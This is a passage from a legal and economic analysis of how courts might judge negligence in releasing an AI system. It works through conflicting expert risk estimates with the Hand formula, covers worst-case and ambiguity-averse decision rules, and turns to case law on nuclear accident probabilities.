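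If the judge excludes C, the developer wins on both readings, because equal belief in A and B gives an expected saving of only about $5 million. The same could happen if C gave no figure and testified only that the precaution would have reduced a "meaningful" risk. Either way, the developer could win without calling its own expert, unless the law shifted the burden of proof to it.

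## Best estimate or reasonable worst case

Even if A, B and C all testify, the lawyers can still argue about what kind of figure the jurors should use. The developer's lawyer will probably ask for a best estimate, a central figure for an uncertain quantity. The plaintiffs' lawyer will ask for a reasonable worst case, a deliberately pessimistic figure that evidence still supports. The developer was not negligent if the jurors use the median of the three experts' figures, 1 in 10,000, as the best estimate, but it was negligent if they use C's 1 in 100 as the reasonable worst case.

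The Hand formula doesn't specify how cautiously to estimate the probability. Regulators and emergency planners have faced that question for decades, and American courts have reviewed some of their answers.

### What "best estimate" can mean

The mean of the three experts' figures is 1 in 297, so a plaintiff could also call that the best estimate and win with it. The same problem can arise with a single witness. Suppose an expert thinks the risk reduction is equally likely to be above or below 1 in 10,000, with a 5 percent chance of being above 1 in 300. Suppose also that the expert's uncertainty is lognormal, meaning it forms a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the figure by ten. The table shows four figures this expert could truthfully give.

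| Figure | Risk reduction | Expected loss avoided | Under the Hand formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely value | About 1 in 940,000 | $106,000 | Not negligent |
| Median | 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | Not negligent |
| Mean | About 1 in 1,030 | $97 million | Negligent |
| 95th percentile | 1 in 300 | $333 million | Negligent |

People use "best estimate" to mean any of the first three, and here the mean is about 900 times the most likely value. A lawyer who hears an expert give a best estimate should ask which of the three the expert means.

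### Worst cases in British emergency planning

The British government plans for emergencies with reasonable worst-case scenarios. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) describes one as the worst plausible version of a risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. Earlier official guidance, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, asked for a scenario that was "challenging yet plausible" and based on evidence. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) warns that these scenarios do not predict what is most likely to happen.

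"Worst case" here describes how bad the event would be. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, from the 2023 edition of the register, gives the chance of each scenario separately. In the 2026 edition's pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill, and the government puts the likelihood of that scenario at 5 to 25 percent over five years. Plaintiffs therefore couldn't cite the register as a precedent for using a pessimistic probability. Its pessimism is about the size of the loss, and in the example case everyone already accepts a loss of $100 billion.

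The approach has critics even as a planning method. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* recommends that governments stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range. Civil Service World's *Covid inquiry's first report calls for fundamental reform to civil emergency planning* reports that Mark Sedwill, the former head of the civil service, told the inquiry that the government acted slowly early in the pandemic because it focused too much on the worst case and too little on what was likely.

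The register wouldn't give a court a figure for AI anyway. When a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which humans lose control of AI, Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the government that it kept all the risks under review. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* came out that July, and its guide still treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that the government assesses by another method.

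### Cautious assumptions about chemicals

The US Environmental Protection Agency has often used pessimistic estimates of probability. When estimating how strongly a chemical causes cancer, it has traditionally used the upper end of a 95 percent confidence range. In its 1986 guidelines, it called the result a plausible upper limit and acknowledged that the true risk could be as low as zero.

In the Benzene case of 1980, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered how cautious an agency may be. Benzene causes leukemia, and nobody had found a level of exposure that was certainly safe. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had therefore cut the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The Court struck down the new limit because OSHA had not found that the old limit left a significant risk.

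Justice Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show that a significant risk more likely than not existed. He thought a 1 in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly insignificant, while a reasonable person might well act on a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from breathing gasoline vapor. A's figure, B's figure and the break-even probability in the example case all fall in the wide gap between those two probabilities.

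But Stevens also allowed OSHA to use "conservative assumptions" in interpreting its data and to risk protecting workers too much, as long as "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported the assumptions. A plaintiff could argue that C's figure qualifies, but only three of the nine justices joined that part of the opinion, and it relied on a statute that told OSHA to use the best available evidence. OSHA also had data on deaths, including seven more leukemia deaths than expected among about 600 workers in one study, while nothing similar supports C's estimate of the total risk.

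### The rule that required a worst case

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. For several years, under regulations from the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, an agency that couldn't get or afford important information had to include a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable that case was.

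The council replaced the rule in 1986. It explained that "one can always conjure up a worse 'worst case'" by adding another variable, and it quoted the psychologist Paul Slovic, who said nobody knew how to do such an analysis. The new rule still required agencies to describe remote but severe consequences, and it required them to base the description on credible scientific evidence.

In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Forest Service had studied a proposed ski resort in Washington State but was unsure how it would affect a herd of mule deer. An appeals court ordered a worst-case analysis, although the federal Council on Environmental Quality had dropped its rule requiring one. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling, holding that the National Environmental Policy Act had never required such an analysis and that the council had good reasons for the change. The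 Court added that the Act controls only procedure, so the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if it expected to lose every deer, as long as it had studied the loss first. The decision therefore covers what an agency must investigate and disclose, and it doesn't settle how much weight an extreme figure deserves.

The oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska while the Court was preparing its opinion. *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation* recounts that more than ten million gallons of oil escaped and overwhelmed efforts to contain it. The spill is a good reason to plan for severe accidents, but the 1986 rule still required agencies to consider them.

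### The benefit of the doubt

The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023) is the clearest judicial rejection of worst-case assumptions. The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to ensure that their actions, including licensing fisheries, are "not likely" to jeopardize a protected species. About 368 North Atlantic right whales were left. The Fisheries Service had records of American fishing gear killing or seriously injuring just two of them between 2010 and 2018, but it couldn't trace most entanglements and thought most deaths went unseen. It resolved its doubts in favor of the whales and estimated that lobster and crab gear in federal waters killed about 46 every ten years. It admitted that its projections "very likely" overestimated the chance of a declining population.

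The court held that the Service was neither required nor allowed to do this. It read "likely" to mean more likely than not, and said the statute called for the best available data, "not the most pessimistic." The court reasoned that when Congress wants an agency to be cautious, it says so, as it did when it required "an adequate margin of safety" in air quality standards. The D.C. Circuit threw out the Service's analysis of the two fisheries and sent the resulting restrictions back to the agency.

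*Turning Tides*, an article in *Ecology Law Quarterly* that criticizes the ruling, argues that it prevents the Service from using predictive models to judge whether a species is in danger. That claim seems too strong, because the court promised to defer to scientific predictions made without a bias toward the species. But when nobody can make a reasoned prediction, a situation the court called "brute uncertainty," the Service must disregard the possible effect altogether, because its regulations cover only effects that are reasonably certain to occur.

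President Trump cited the whale case in a May 2025 executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. Under the order, federal agencies should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions" only when the law requires it or when the assumptions are "otherwise pertinent" to the agency's work. The second exception is vague enough to cover a lot. A federal agency that based an AI safety rule on C's figure would probably have to explain why it was not overly precautionary. But the order applies to agencies, and it gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government in court.

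### Agencies and negligence courts

None of these rules binds a court in a negligence case. The court decisions interpret particular statutes and the order instructs federal agencies, while negligence is mostly state law made by judges. The word "likely" mattered in the D.C. Circuit case because Congress had put it in the statute, so the case is weak support for a developer who might argue that jurors should ignore any harm that was not likely. The Hand formula multiplies the probability by the loss so that unlikely harms count too.

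Plaintiffs would have similar trouble with the Benzene case. Stevens was willing to let OSHA rely on uncertain assumptions partly because it could keep monitoring workers and change the limit if the assumptions proved wrong. A court that orders a developer to pay $100 billion usually can't revise the verdict when better estimates appear.

One part of the D.C. Circuit's reasoning does apply well to a trial. The court objected that the Service's scientists had built a preference for whales into their analysis, when their job was to assess the facts and describe the uncertainty. Expert witnesses have a similar job, so C should give the jurors an unbiased estimate and a range, and leave them to decide how cautious a reasonable developer would have been.

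### How caution compounds

An expert who is a little cautious at every step can reach an extreme figure without meaning to. The earlier conversion of a 1 in 5 chance of an AI catastrophe this century into a risk reduction of 1 in 5,000, for example, used three fractions: the developer's share of the risk, this system's share of the developer's risk, and the share that the precaution would have removed.

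Suppose each fraction is a median, with a 5 percent chance that the true value is more than three times as high. A cautious expert might use the 95th percentile of each fraction, which triples all three. The result is 27 times as large, or about 1 in 185.

The expert might describe this as a 95th-percentile estimate, but it is much more extreme. Suppose the three fractions are independent and lognormal, and the logarithm of each has the same standard deviation, σ. The 95th percentile of each logarithm is 1.645σ above its median. Multiplying the fractions adds their logarithms, so the logarithm of the product is 3 × 1.645σ, or 4.935σ, above its median. But high values of one fraction often coincide with low values of another, so the standard deviation of the total is only √3 × σ, about 1.732σ. The cautious estimate is therefore

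4.935σ ÷ 1.732σ ≈ 2.85 standard deviations above the median,

which is about the 99.8th percentile. The chance that the true figure is even higher is about 0.2 percent, instead of the 5 percent the expert intended.

The actual 95th percentile of the product is about 1 in 750, and the mean is about 1 in 2,560. Using the mean, the precaution was worth $39 million, and the developer was right not to spend $50 million on it. Using the expert's figure, it was worth $540 million. If the fractions tend to be high or low together, the exaggeration is smaller, and it disappears if they are perfectly correlated. The other side's lawyer should ask for the median and range of each fraction, because nobody can tell from the final figure how much caution went into it.

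### Hidden caution and irreversible loss

The economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986) that cautious estimates exaggerate some risks more than others, so a regulator who relies on them spends money in the wrong places. They preferred expected values.

Suppose a developer can afford only one of two $50 million precautions. The first would reduce the risk of a $100 billion loss by 1 in 1,000 on average, with a 95th percentile of 1 in 900. The second would reduce it by 1 in 2,500 on average, but people understand it less well, and its 95th percentile is 1 in 750. The first avoids an expected $100 million and the second $40 million. A developer that compared the 95th percentiles would choose the second and be less safe.

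Justice Powell had made a related point in the Benzene case. Thousands of chemicals pose risks that someone could call significant, and he thought regulating them without considering costs would lead to "a lower effective level of safety." The D.C. Circuit added that caution on behalf of one protected species can harm another.

People who favor caution can reply that a developer can still release a system it delayed unnecessarily, but nobody can bring back people killed in a catastrophe. *Thinking About the "Practically Unthinkable"*, an article published by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, quotes two versions of this argument. The columnist Thomas Friedman wrote that he would buy insurance against a 1 percent chance of an irreversible and potentially catastrophic problem. Vice President Dick Cheney wanted the government to treat a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic terrorist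 attack as a certainty when deciding how to respond.

These are very different policies. Someone who buys insurance still asks whether the price is reasonable for the risk. If the developer treated C's 1 in 100 as a certainty, it would have to pay up to $100 billion for the precaution, a hundred times what the precaution would be worth even at C's probability. Excessive caution can also cause irreversible harm. If the system would have helped doctors, some patients might die during an unnecessary delay.

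Irreversibility is a good reason to put a higher value on the loss, and a reason to wait if the developer would learn something useful in the meantime. But it doesn't make the catastrophe more probable, so a court that raised both the loss and the probability because deaths are permanent would count the same fact twice. Nichols and Zeckhauser therefore have the better argument about how to estimate the probability. The main alternative is a maxmin rule, under which the court would deliberately judge each option by the worst probability in a plausible range.

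### What a reasonable developer would have used

The jurors have to judge the developer by what it knew or should have known when it released the system. Courts applying the National Environmental Policy Act have used a similar standard, quoted in *Thinking About the "Practically Unthinkable"*. An agency must discuss an effect if it is likely enough that "a person of ordinary prudence would take it into account." If a respected researcher had published good reasons for C's view before the release, a prudent developer would have considered it, without having to assume it was right.

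The mean is the best figure for this purpose, for the same reasons that favor the expected-saving reading of the plaintiffs' burden. A company that made many such decisions and bore all the gains and losses itself would generally do best by using the mean. A real developer would go bankrupt long before paying $100 billion, so it might be tempted to ignore the largest losses, but the Hand formula counts harm to others in full.

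The median would be a poor guide because it ignores how high C's figure is. A reasonable worst case would reflect that figure, but it would be the same whether C's view was quite plausible or barely plausible.

The developer's records could show which figure it considered reasonable at the time. If it used cautious estimates when protecting its own data centers and medians when considering harm to the public, jurors could fairly conclude that it took more care of its own property. A developer that wrote down its estimate before the release, said whether it was a mean or a median, and used the same method for other decisions would be much easier to defend. A vague reassurance would help less. Before the 2011 tsunami, a report on how the Fukushima nuclear plant would manage accidents called a severe accident "practically unthinkable," a description that gave no probability and no way to judge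 whether another precaution was worth its cost.

A reasonable worst case can still help a developer before a release. If a precaution costs more than it would be worth even at the most pessimistic credible probability, the developer can leave it out without being negligent under the Hand formula. In the example case, if the precaution had cost $2 billion, the developer would not have been negligent even on C's estimate.

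## Ambiguity aversion and risks that cannot be quantified

The mean of the three experts' figures in the example case is 1 in 297. A developer that relies on this mean treats it the same as a risk reduction of 1 in 297 that an engineer had measured in thousands of trials. Many people would treat the two differently, because they prefer a known probability to an unknown one and give extra weight to bad outcomes when they don't know the probability. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, where ambiguity means uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. If a reasonable developer would share this attitude, omitting the precaution might be negligent even when, judged by the mean, it wasn't worth its cost.

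### Knight's distinction and Ellsberg's urn

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can express as a numerical probability, from uncertainty, which they can't. He thought uncertainty applied when people had no data on frequencies or when an event was in some sense unique, and a first AI catastrophe fits both descriptions. The statistician Leonard Savage and others later showed that anyone whose bets follow certain rules of consistency acts as if they had a probability for every event. If everyone followed those rules, Knight's distinction would make no difference to behavior.

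*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes a test of this claim. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays $100.

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1 in 3 |
| II | Black | Between 0 and 2 in 3 |
| III | Red or yellow | Between 1 in 3 and 1 |
| IV | Black or yellow | 2 in 3 |

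Most people prefer I to II, and also IV to III. No probabilities fit both choices. Preferring I to II implies that red is more likely than black:

P(red) > P(black).

Preferring IV to III implies

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow),

and subtracting P(yellow) from both sides leaves P(black) > P(red). The two choices contradict each other if they reveal probabilities. They make sense if people simply like to know their chances.

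Ellsberg had put such questions to colleagues informally, not in a controlled experiment, but later experiments found the same pattern. After seeing the contradiction, some people changed their answers, while others, including Savage, wanted to keep them. Ellsberg thought ambiguity depended on how much information people had and how reliable and consistent it was. He named widely differing expectations as one sign of ambiguity, and the experts' figures, which are 10,000 times apart, are a clear example.

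### Three rules for unknown probabilities

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule called maxmin expected utility in 1989. The decision-maker starts with a set of plausible probabilities instead of one, calculates each option's expected result under every probability in the set, and chooses the option whose worst expected result is best. In the urn example, the lowest possible chance of winning is 1 in 3 for bet I and zero for bet II, and it is 2 in 3 for bet IV and 1 in 3 for bet III. A decision-maker following the rule therefore makes the usual choices, I over II and IV over III.

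In the example case, the rule compares the expected loss with and without the precaution.

| Expert | Total risk | Expected loss without the precaution | Expected loss with it, plus its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $59.9 million |
| B | 1 in 100 | $1 billion | $1.04 billion |
| C | 1 in 10 | $10 billion | $9.05 billion |

C's figures are the worst for both options, and on those figures the precaution is the better choice.

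Pure maxmin ignores A and B entirely. A weighted version gives part of the weight to the worst case and the rest to the best. With a weight of w on C and the remainder on A, the precaution is worth taking if

w × $1 billion + (1 − w) × $100,000 > $50 million,

which is true when w is above about 5 percent. A court could therefore give 95 percent of the weight to A's figure and still find a breach.

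Ordinary averaging gives the same threshold as the maxmin rule, but a weight in the maxmin rule also reflects caution. A juror who thinks C has a 2 percent chance of being right could give C's figure 5 percent of the weight, because the 2 percent is itself a guess.

Ellsberg used a slightly different mixture, which combines the decision-maker's best estimate with the worst reasonable one and gives the best estimate more weight the more confidence it deserves. Suppose the jurors are 49 percent confident in A, 49 percent in B and 2 percent in C, so their best estimate of the expected saving is $25 million. Moving 2.6 percent of the weight from that estimate to C's $1 billion raises the figure to $50 million. In this case ambiguity aversion matters only for jurors who give C very little credence, because the others would find a breach by ordinary averaging.

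The third rule is the smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005. It uses second-order probabilities, so each expert counts according to how believable they are, but it passes each expected result through a curve before averaging:

value of an option = Σ μᵢ × φ(expected utility according to expert i),

where μᵢ is the belief in expert i and φ is a curve that makes bad results count more than in proportion. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary averaging.

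One simple curve squares each expected loss. With beliefs of 49, 49 and 2 percent, the average expected loss is $695 million without the precaution and $720 million with it, so the developer should not buy the precaution. Squaring the expected losses (in billions of dollars) before averaging gives 2.49 without the precaution and 2.17 with it, so the developer should buy it.

A follower of Savage would object that all three rules count the worst case twice, because the average already includes C's view at whatever weight the evidence supports. Ellsberg anticipated this objection. His imagined decision-maker replies that the average deserves little trust, and that he would rely on it in a bet for pennies but, when the stakes are high, wants an option that does tolerably well whichever estimate is right. Ellsberg himself found neither side's argument compelling.

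### Accident law under ambiguity

Economists have used these decision rules to predict how much care people take under different liability rules. *A Unilateral Accident Model Under Ambiguity* (Teitelbaum, 2007) models an injurer who doesn't fully trust their own estimate of the risk and so gives extra weight to the best and worst outcomes. As ambiguity increases, optimistic injurers take less care and pessimistic ones take more. Neither negligence nor strict liability reliably produces the right amount of care, but ambiguity seems to affect negligence less.

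*Ambiguity and Accident Law* (Chakravarty and Kelsey, 2016) extends the model to accidents that victims can also help prevent, and uses the 2010 BP oil spill as one example. Under strict liability, ambiguity-averse parties take too much care, and a firm might abandon a project that would have benefited society. Under negligence, an injurer who falls just short of the standard of care owes full damages, but owes nothing once they meet it. This sudden drop in liability keeps all but the most optimistic injurers at the standard.

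The extra care depends on what the precaution does. In their formula, each outcome's value is

δ(1 − α) × best + δα × worst + (1 − δ) × expected,

where δ measures ambiguity and α pessimism. Suppose a developer expects to pay for any catastrophe, and the precaution lowers only its probability, leaving the loss at $100 billion. The worst outcome then keeps the same weight whatever the developer does, and only the last term responds to the precaution. With δ at 10 percent, the saving on B's figures falls from $10 million to $9 million, so ambiguity makes this developer slightly less careful.

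Some experimental evidence supports preferring negligence. Pannequin and Ropaul (2015) found that both ambiguity-averse and ambiguity-loving subjects chose the best level of self-insurance (spending to make a loss smaller) under negligence but not under strict liability. The models also assume that everyone knows the standard. The developer in the example case didn't know whether a court would adopt A's figure or C's, so it had no clear standard to meet.

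The economist Franzoni (2015), in *Optimal liability design under risk and ambiguity*, reaches a different conclusion because he treats ambiguity aversion as reasonable. For Teitelbaum it distorts the injurer's decisions, and good law limits the damage. For Franzoni it is a cost that somebody bears, like the worry of living near a chemical plant that may or may not be dangerous. He measures it with the smooth model:

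ambiguity premium = ½ × θ × variance of beliefs about the probability × loss²,

where θ is the victim's degree of ambiguity aversion. Strict liability is better if the injurer is less averse to uncertainty than the victim and can estimate the risk more precisely, which often describes a large company.

Under negligence, victims' ambiguity aversion raises the standard of care in his model only if more care narrows the spread of beliefs. The precaution in the example case narrows the range of the experts' estimates of the total risk from about 10 percentage points to 9. Other safeguards might widen it. Suppose everyone agrees that a system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the developer is considering an automatic shutdown mechanism. Half the experts think it would cut the chance to 0.1%, and half think attackers could exploit it, raising the chance to 1.5%. The mechanism lowers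 the average estimate to 0.8%, but it also creates disagreement where there was none, so sufficiently ambiguity-averse victims would rather do without it.

Because the premium in this formula depends on the square of each person's loss, dividing a loss equally among a million people makes the total premium a million times smaller. Franzoni (2017), in *Liability law under scientific uncertainty*, therefore finds negligence better than strict liability when a harm is spread over very many victims, however averse they are. This reasoning works for money but not for deaths, because a death can't be divided among many people. The formula is also an approximation, accurate mainly for small losses, so a court shouldn't use it to put a price on the ambiguity of a catastrophe.

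### The developer, the public and the jury

A developer's attitude to ambiguity helps to predict what it will do, so a regulator would want to know about it. *Does Ambiguity Matter for Ex Ante Regulation and Ex Post Liability?* (Bolt and Espinola-Arredondo, 2017) finds that uncertainty-averse managers spend too much on precautions, contrary to earlier work. But a developer's attitude to ambiguity shouldn't set the standard of care. Negligence law doesn't excuse careless drivers because they enjoy danger. Nor should it hold a developer liable just because it took fewer precautions than its own unusual caution called for.

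Jurors may be ambiguity-averse too, and conflicting testimony could make them uneasy about any verdict. Their unease wouldn't clearly favor either side, because the worst mistake could be either imposing a $100 billion judgment on a careful company or denying compensation to the victims of a careless one. The burden of proof already determines who loses when the evidence is thin, so a juror who also leaned toward C out of caution would be changing that rule without saying so.

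The public has the strongest claim, since it bears the danger and didn't choose it. Franzoni (2024), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, makes a related argument about beliefs. He supposes that injurers and victims hold different estimates of the risk, all compatible with the evidence, and asks what rules they would agree on in advance. Under negligence, victims bear the loss whenever the injurer meets the standard, so he would base the standard on the victims' estimate. If the public reasonably believed C, it could then hold the developer to C's figure even if the developer's managers sincerely believed A.

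That argument doesn't rely on ambiguity aversion, because Franzoni assumes here that both sides are neutral about ambiguity, so only the mean of each side's beliefs matters. He also finds that when victims think harm is more likely than the injurer does, strict liability with damages above the actual harm would be better than negligence. In a real case, the public also wouldn't have a single estimate for the court to adopt.

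### The case for a stricter standard of care

Two American law professors have defended extra caution where probabilities are unknown. Daniel Farber, in *Uncertainty* (2011), proposed that regulators use a form of weighted maxmin, looking at both the best and the worst plausible case. Cass Sunstein, in *Maximin* (2020), considered maxmin a bad rule for most regulation, but thought it could make sense when the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities, especially if avoiding it doesn't cost too much. An argument for the plaintiffs can use their reasoning, with a last premise to carry it from regulation to negligence:

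1. Nobody can give a reliable probability for the harm.
2. The worst plausible outcome is catastrophic.
3. People exposed to it would reasonably pay extra to avoid an unknown chance of it.
4. The precaution is cheap by comparison and doesn't sacrifice large benefits.
5. A reasonable developer takes account of what those people would reasonably pay.

If all five are true, leaving out the precaution can be negligent even though its cost exceeds the expected saving on the best available estimate.

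A court should apply any extra caution only to the total risk, because experts can test what share of that risk the precaution would remove. Nobody disputes that a $100 billion loss is catastrophic, and $50 million is 0.05% of it.

The claim about what people would pay is less certain than Ellsberg's urn suggests, because his bets were about winning money. According to Chakravarty and Kelsey, a minority of choices in experiments favor unknown odds over known ones, and this is most common when people face losses or very unlikely events. An AI catastrophe would be both a loss and very unlikely, so a plaintiff would need evidence about how people regard that kind of danger, for which bets on colored balls are a poor substitute.

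The hardest step is extending ambiguity aversion from regulation to negligence. One argument for doing so is that the Restatement doesn't require courts to multiply a mean probability by a loss. Another is that if people reasonably dislike living under an unknown danger, a considerate developer would care about that. The argument against is that the developer had no way to find out how strongly the public disliked ambiguity or how much weight a jury would give the worst case. A choice between 2 and 6 percent could decide the verdict, and there is no agreed method for making it.

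Ordinary risk aversion may give a court a less controversial reason than ambiguity aversion to require more care than the expected loss alone would justify. Franzoni (2025), in *Efficient liability law with costly insurance*, argues that it justifies this higher standard because insurance often costs victims 30 to 40 percent more than it pays out on average. This argument applies even when the probability is known.

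### Changing one's mind halfway

Ambiguity-averse people can make plans that they will later be willing to abandon, whatever they learn in the meantime. Suppose a gambler with Ellsberg's urn bets on black or yellow rather than on red or yellow. After the draw, someone announces whether the ball is yellow and offers to swap the bet for the one the gambler turned down. If the ball is yellow, both bets win and the gambler doesn't care which one they hold. If it isn't, the choice is between black and red, and the gambler prefers red enough to pay for the swap.

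A developer could do the same over several rounds of testing. It might adopt a reasonable release plan and then want to drop it after the first round, even though it had planned for that result. A court would have trouble saying which decision a reasonable developer should have followed.

One reply is that people can commit themselves to the original plan. Another, which Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider worked out in 2003, is to restrict the set of probabilities in a way that prevents such reversals. But in this example the restriction would make the gambler bet on red or yellow from the start, which removes the preference that Ellsberg set out to explain. The objection is less serious for a court judging one omitted precaution at one release than for a developer looking for a policy to follow over many years.

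### Which estimates belong in the set

A maxmin rule depends on the most extreme estimate in the set, so somebody has to decide whose estimates are plausible enough to include. Expert D put the total risk at 1 in 2, but including D's estimates would hurt the plaintiffs because D thought the precaution would remove only one ten-thousandth of that risk.

If D joins the other three, D's figures become the worst case for both options. The expected loss is $50 billion without the precaution and $50.045 billion with it, counting its cost, so under maxmin the developer should skip the precaution. The version that mixes the best and worst cases gives the same answer at every weight, because neither A nor D thinks the precaution is worth $50 million. C's testimony no longer affects the result, and the developer's lawyers would want the expert who gave the highest probability of catastrophe, provided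 that expert also thought safety testing was useless.

Plaintiffs could ask the court to apply maxmin to the risk reduction alone, using C's 1 in 100 as the reasonable worst case. This would compare the worst mistake the court could make with each choice. Skipping the precaution could cost a net $950 million if C is right, and buying it could waste at most $50 million. Economists call this approach minimax regret. It is a different rule with its own critics, and a court shouldn't use it while claiming to apply maxmin.

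The smooth model handles D better because it accounts for how believable each expert is. If losses are squared and D is given 1 percent, with the earlier beliefs of 49, 49 and 2 percent reduced to make room, the model still favors the precaution. The result reverses only if D is given about 7 percent. But a court that can assign these beliefs can also calculate an ordinary average, so it needs a reason to adjust that average with a curve, and it has to choose the curve.

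### What the public loses by waiting

The benefits of releasing an AI system can be as hard to estimate as its dangers. Suppose the precaution had been a six-month delay that reduced the risk as much as C thinks the testing would have. The system would have helped doctors, and estimates of what their patients would have lost by waiting range from $20 million to $3 billion, with a best estimate of $100 million.

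If the court is cautious only about the catastrophe, it adds $100 million to the $9 billion of expected losses that remain on C's figures. Waiting then costs $9.1 billion in total, compared with $10 billion for releasing at once, so the developer should have waited. If the court is equally cautious about the patients, waiting costs $12 billion at worst, and the developer was right to release. Sunstein accepts the general point and warns that a regulator who looks only at worst cases may also give up a small or unknown chance of an extraordinary benefit.

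Ellsberg saw that his own rule has a related bias toward familiar courses of action, sometimes even high-risk ones, because people know the odds. For example, doctors have good statistics on how many patients die of a disease each year, so an ambiguity-averse court might tolerate those deaths to avoid a less likely danger that nobody can measure.

Supporters of caution can answer that many benefits are easier to measure than the risks, since clinical trials can test a medical system before its release. That is a reason to consider the range of estimates for both the benefits and the risks when comparing them. The objection also has little force against a precaution with a known cost, such as the $50 million one in the example case.

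### Refusing to give any probability

Some people would go further than Knight and say nobody should attach any probability, or even a range, to an event like an AI catastrophe. The British economist G. L. S. Shackle held an extreme view of this kind about any single event. According to Ellsberg, he thought that if a cricket team would bat first only when a die showed one particular number, the only possible answer to who would bat first was "we don't know". Ellsberg responded by offering to bet on the other team. Shackle's view is much more plausible for an AI catastrophe, because there is no record of repeated trials as there is for dice.

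A court that accepted that the risk cannot be quantified would have no P to put in the Hand formula and nothing to compare with the break-even probability of 1 in 2,000. It couldn't tell whether a $50 million round of tests was a better precaution than a $5 billion delay. Maxmin wouldn't help either, because it needs a set of plausible figures. If a precaution could reduce the probability of catastrophe by anything from 0 to 1, it could be worth anything from nothing to $100 billion.

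The developer would then usually win, because the plaintiff bears the burden of proof. The Ninth Circuit has refused to let a federal agency leave terrorism out of an environmental review merely because nobody could quantify the risk. But an agency can comply with such a ruling by studying the danger, whereas a negligence court has to decide who pays.

The problem is worse for harms that nobody had imagined. Franzoni leaves scientifically unknowable risks out of his model because liability commonly requires a foreseeable danger. In *Tort Liability and Unawareness*, Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum see one advantage in a negligence rule for such harms. When a court announces a new standard of care after the first accident, it also tells everyone else about the danger, which protects later victims but not the first ones.

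Complete ignorance is rare, though, and an expert who won't name a number may still be able to compare the risk reduction with a known probability. A lawyer could ask whether the precaution would have been more likely to avert a catastrophe than one ticket is to win a 2,000-ticket lottery with a single winner. The answer would show whether the expert puts the risk reduction above or below the break-even probability of 1 in 2,000. If no expert can answer, the plaintiffs have to prove breach without the formula.

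## How courts have reviewed nuclear accident probabilities

Federal appeals courts have reviewed estimates of the chance of an unprecedented disaster in lawsuits about nuclear power plants. Regulators had to decide whether to license the plants before anyone had seen a severe accident at one, and opponents challenged their probability estimates. Judges usually let the regulators' figures stand, but sometimes refused to let a regulator ignore a danger just because it was unlikely or hard to measure.

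### Probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment calculates the chance of an accident from the chances of the component failures that lead to it. Engineers start with an event that could begin an accident, such as a broken cooling pipe, and list the safeguards that would have to fail before it harmed anyone. They draw an event tree, which splits at each safeguard according to whether it works, and multiply the probabilities along each branch.

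Suppose a pipe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking each year. Emergency cooling fails 1 time in 100, and if the core melts, the containment building around it fails 1 time in 10.

| Emergency cooling | Containment | Calculation | Chance per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | 1/1,000 × 99/100 | About 1 in 1,010 | The core stays intact |
| Fails | Holds | 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 9/10 | About 1 in 111,000 | The core melts, but the radiation stays inside |
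| Fails | Fails | 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Radiation escapes |

The engineers repeat this for other starting events and add up the chances of a release. They don't need a record of past meltdowns, because pipes and pumps fail often enough that engineers can count the failures. Joe Carlsmith also multiplied the probabilities of a series of steps to estimate the risk from AI, but he had to use his own judgment for each probability.

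The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. The 1 in 100 figure might come from two pumps that each fail 1 time in 10, when either pump alone can cool the reactor. If both pumps also depend on a power supply that fails 1 time in 20, the cooling fails about 6 percent of the time, and the chance of a release is about 1 in 168,000.

An error like this matters more for some precautions than for others. A third pump would lower the yearly chance of a release by about 9 in 10 million whether or not the pumps share a power supply. A perfectly reliable backup power supply would lower it by about 50 in 10 million, but an engineer who overlooked the shared supply would see no benefit in adding a backup. A court could therefore get a usable estimate of the risk reduction from an assessment with the wrong total, depending on which precaution the plaintiffs had chosen.

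### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, at first relied on expert opinion. According to its 1957 report on reactor accidents, quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Carolina Environmental Study Group v. United States* (1975), some experts refused to give a probability because they thought a number would be meaningless. The others estimated that each large reactor had a chance of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion per year of an accident with major effects on the public. The highest estimate was 10,000 times the lowest, the same ratio as between C and A in the example case.

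The Reactor Safety Study, published in 1975 by a team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen, replaced these opinions with event trees. It put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 a year for each reactor. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 1957 range, because Rasmussen's team expected most melts to do little harm outside the plant.

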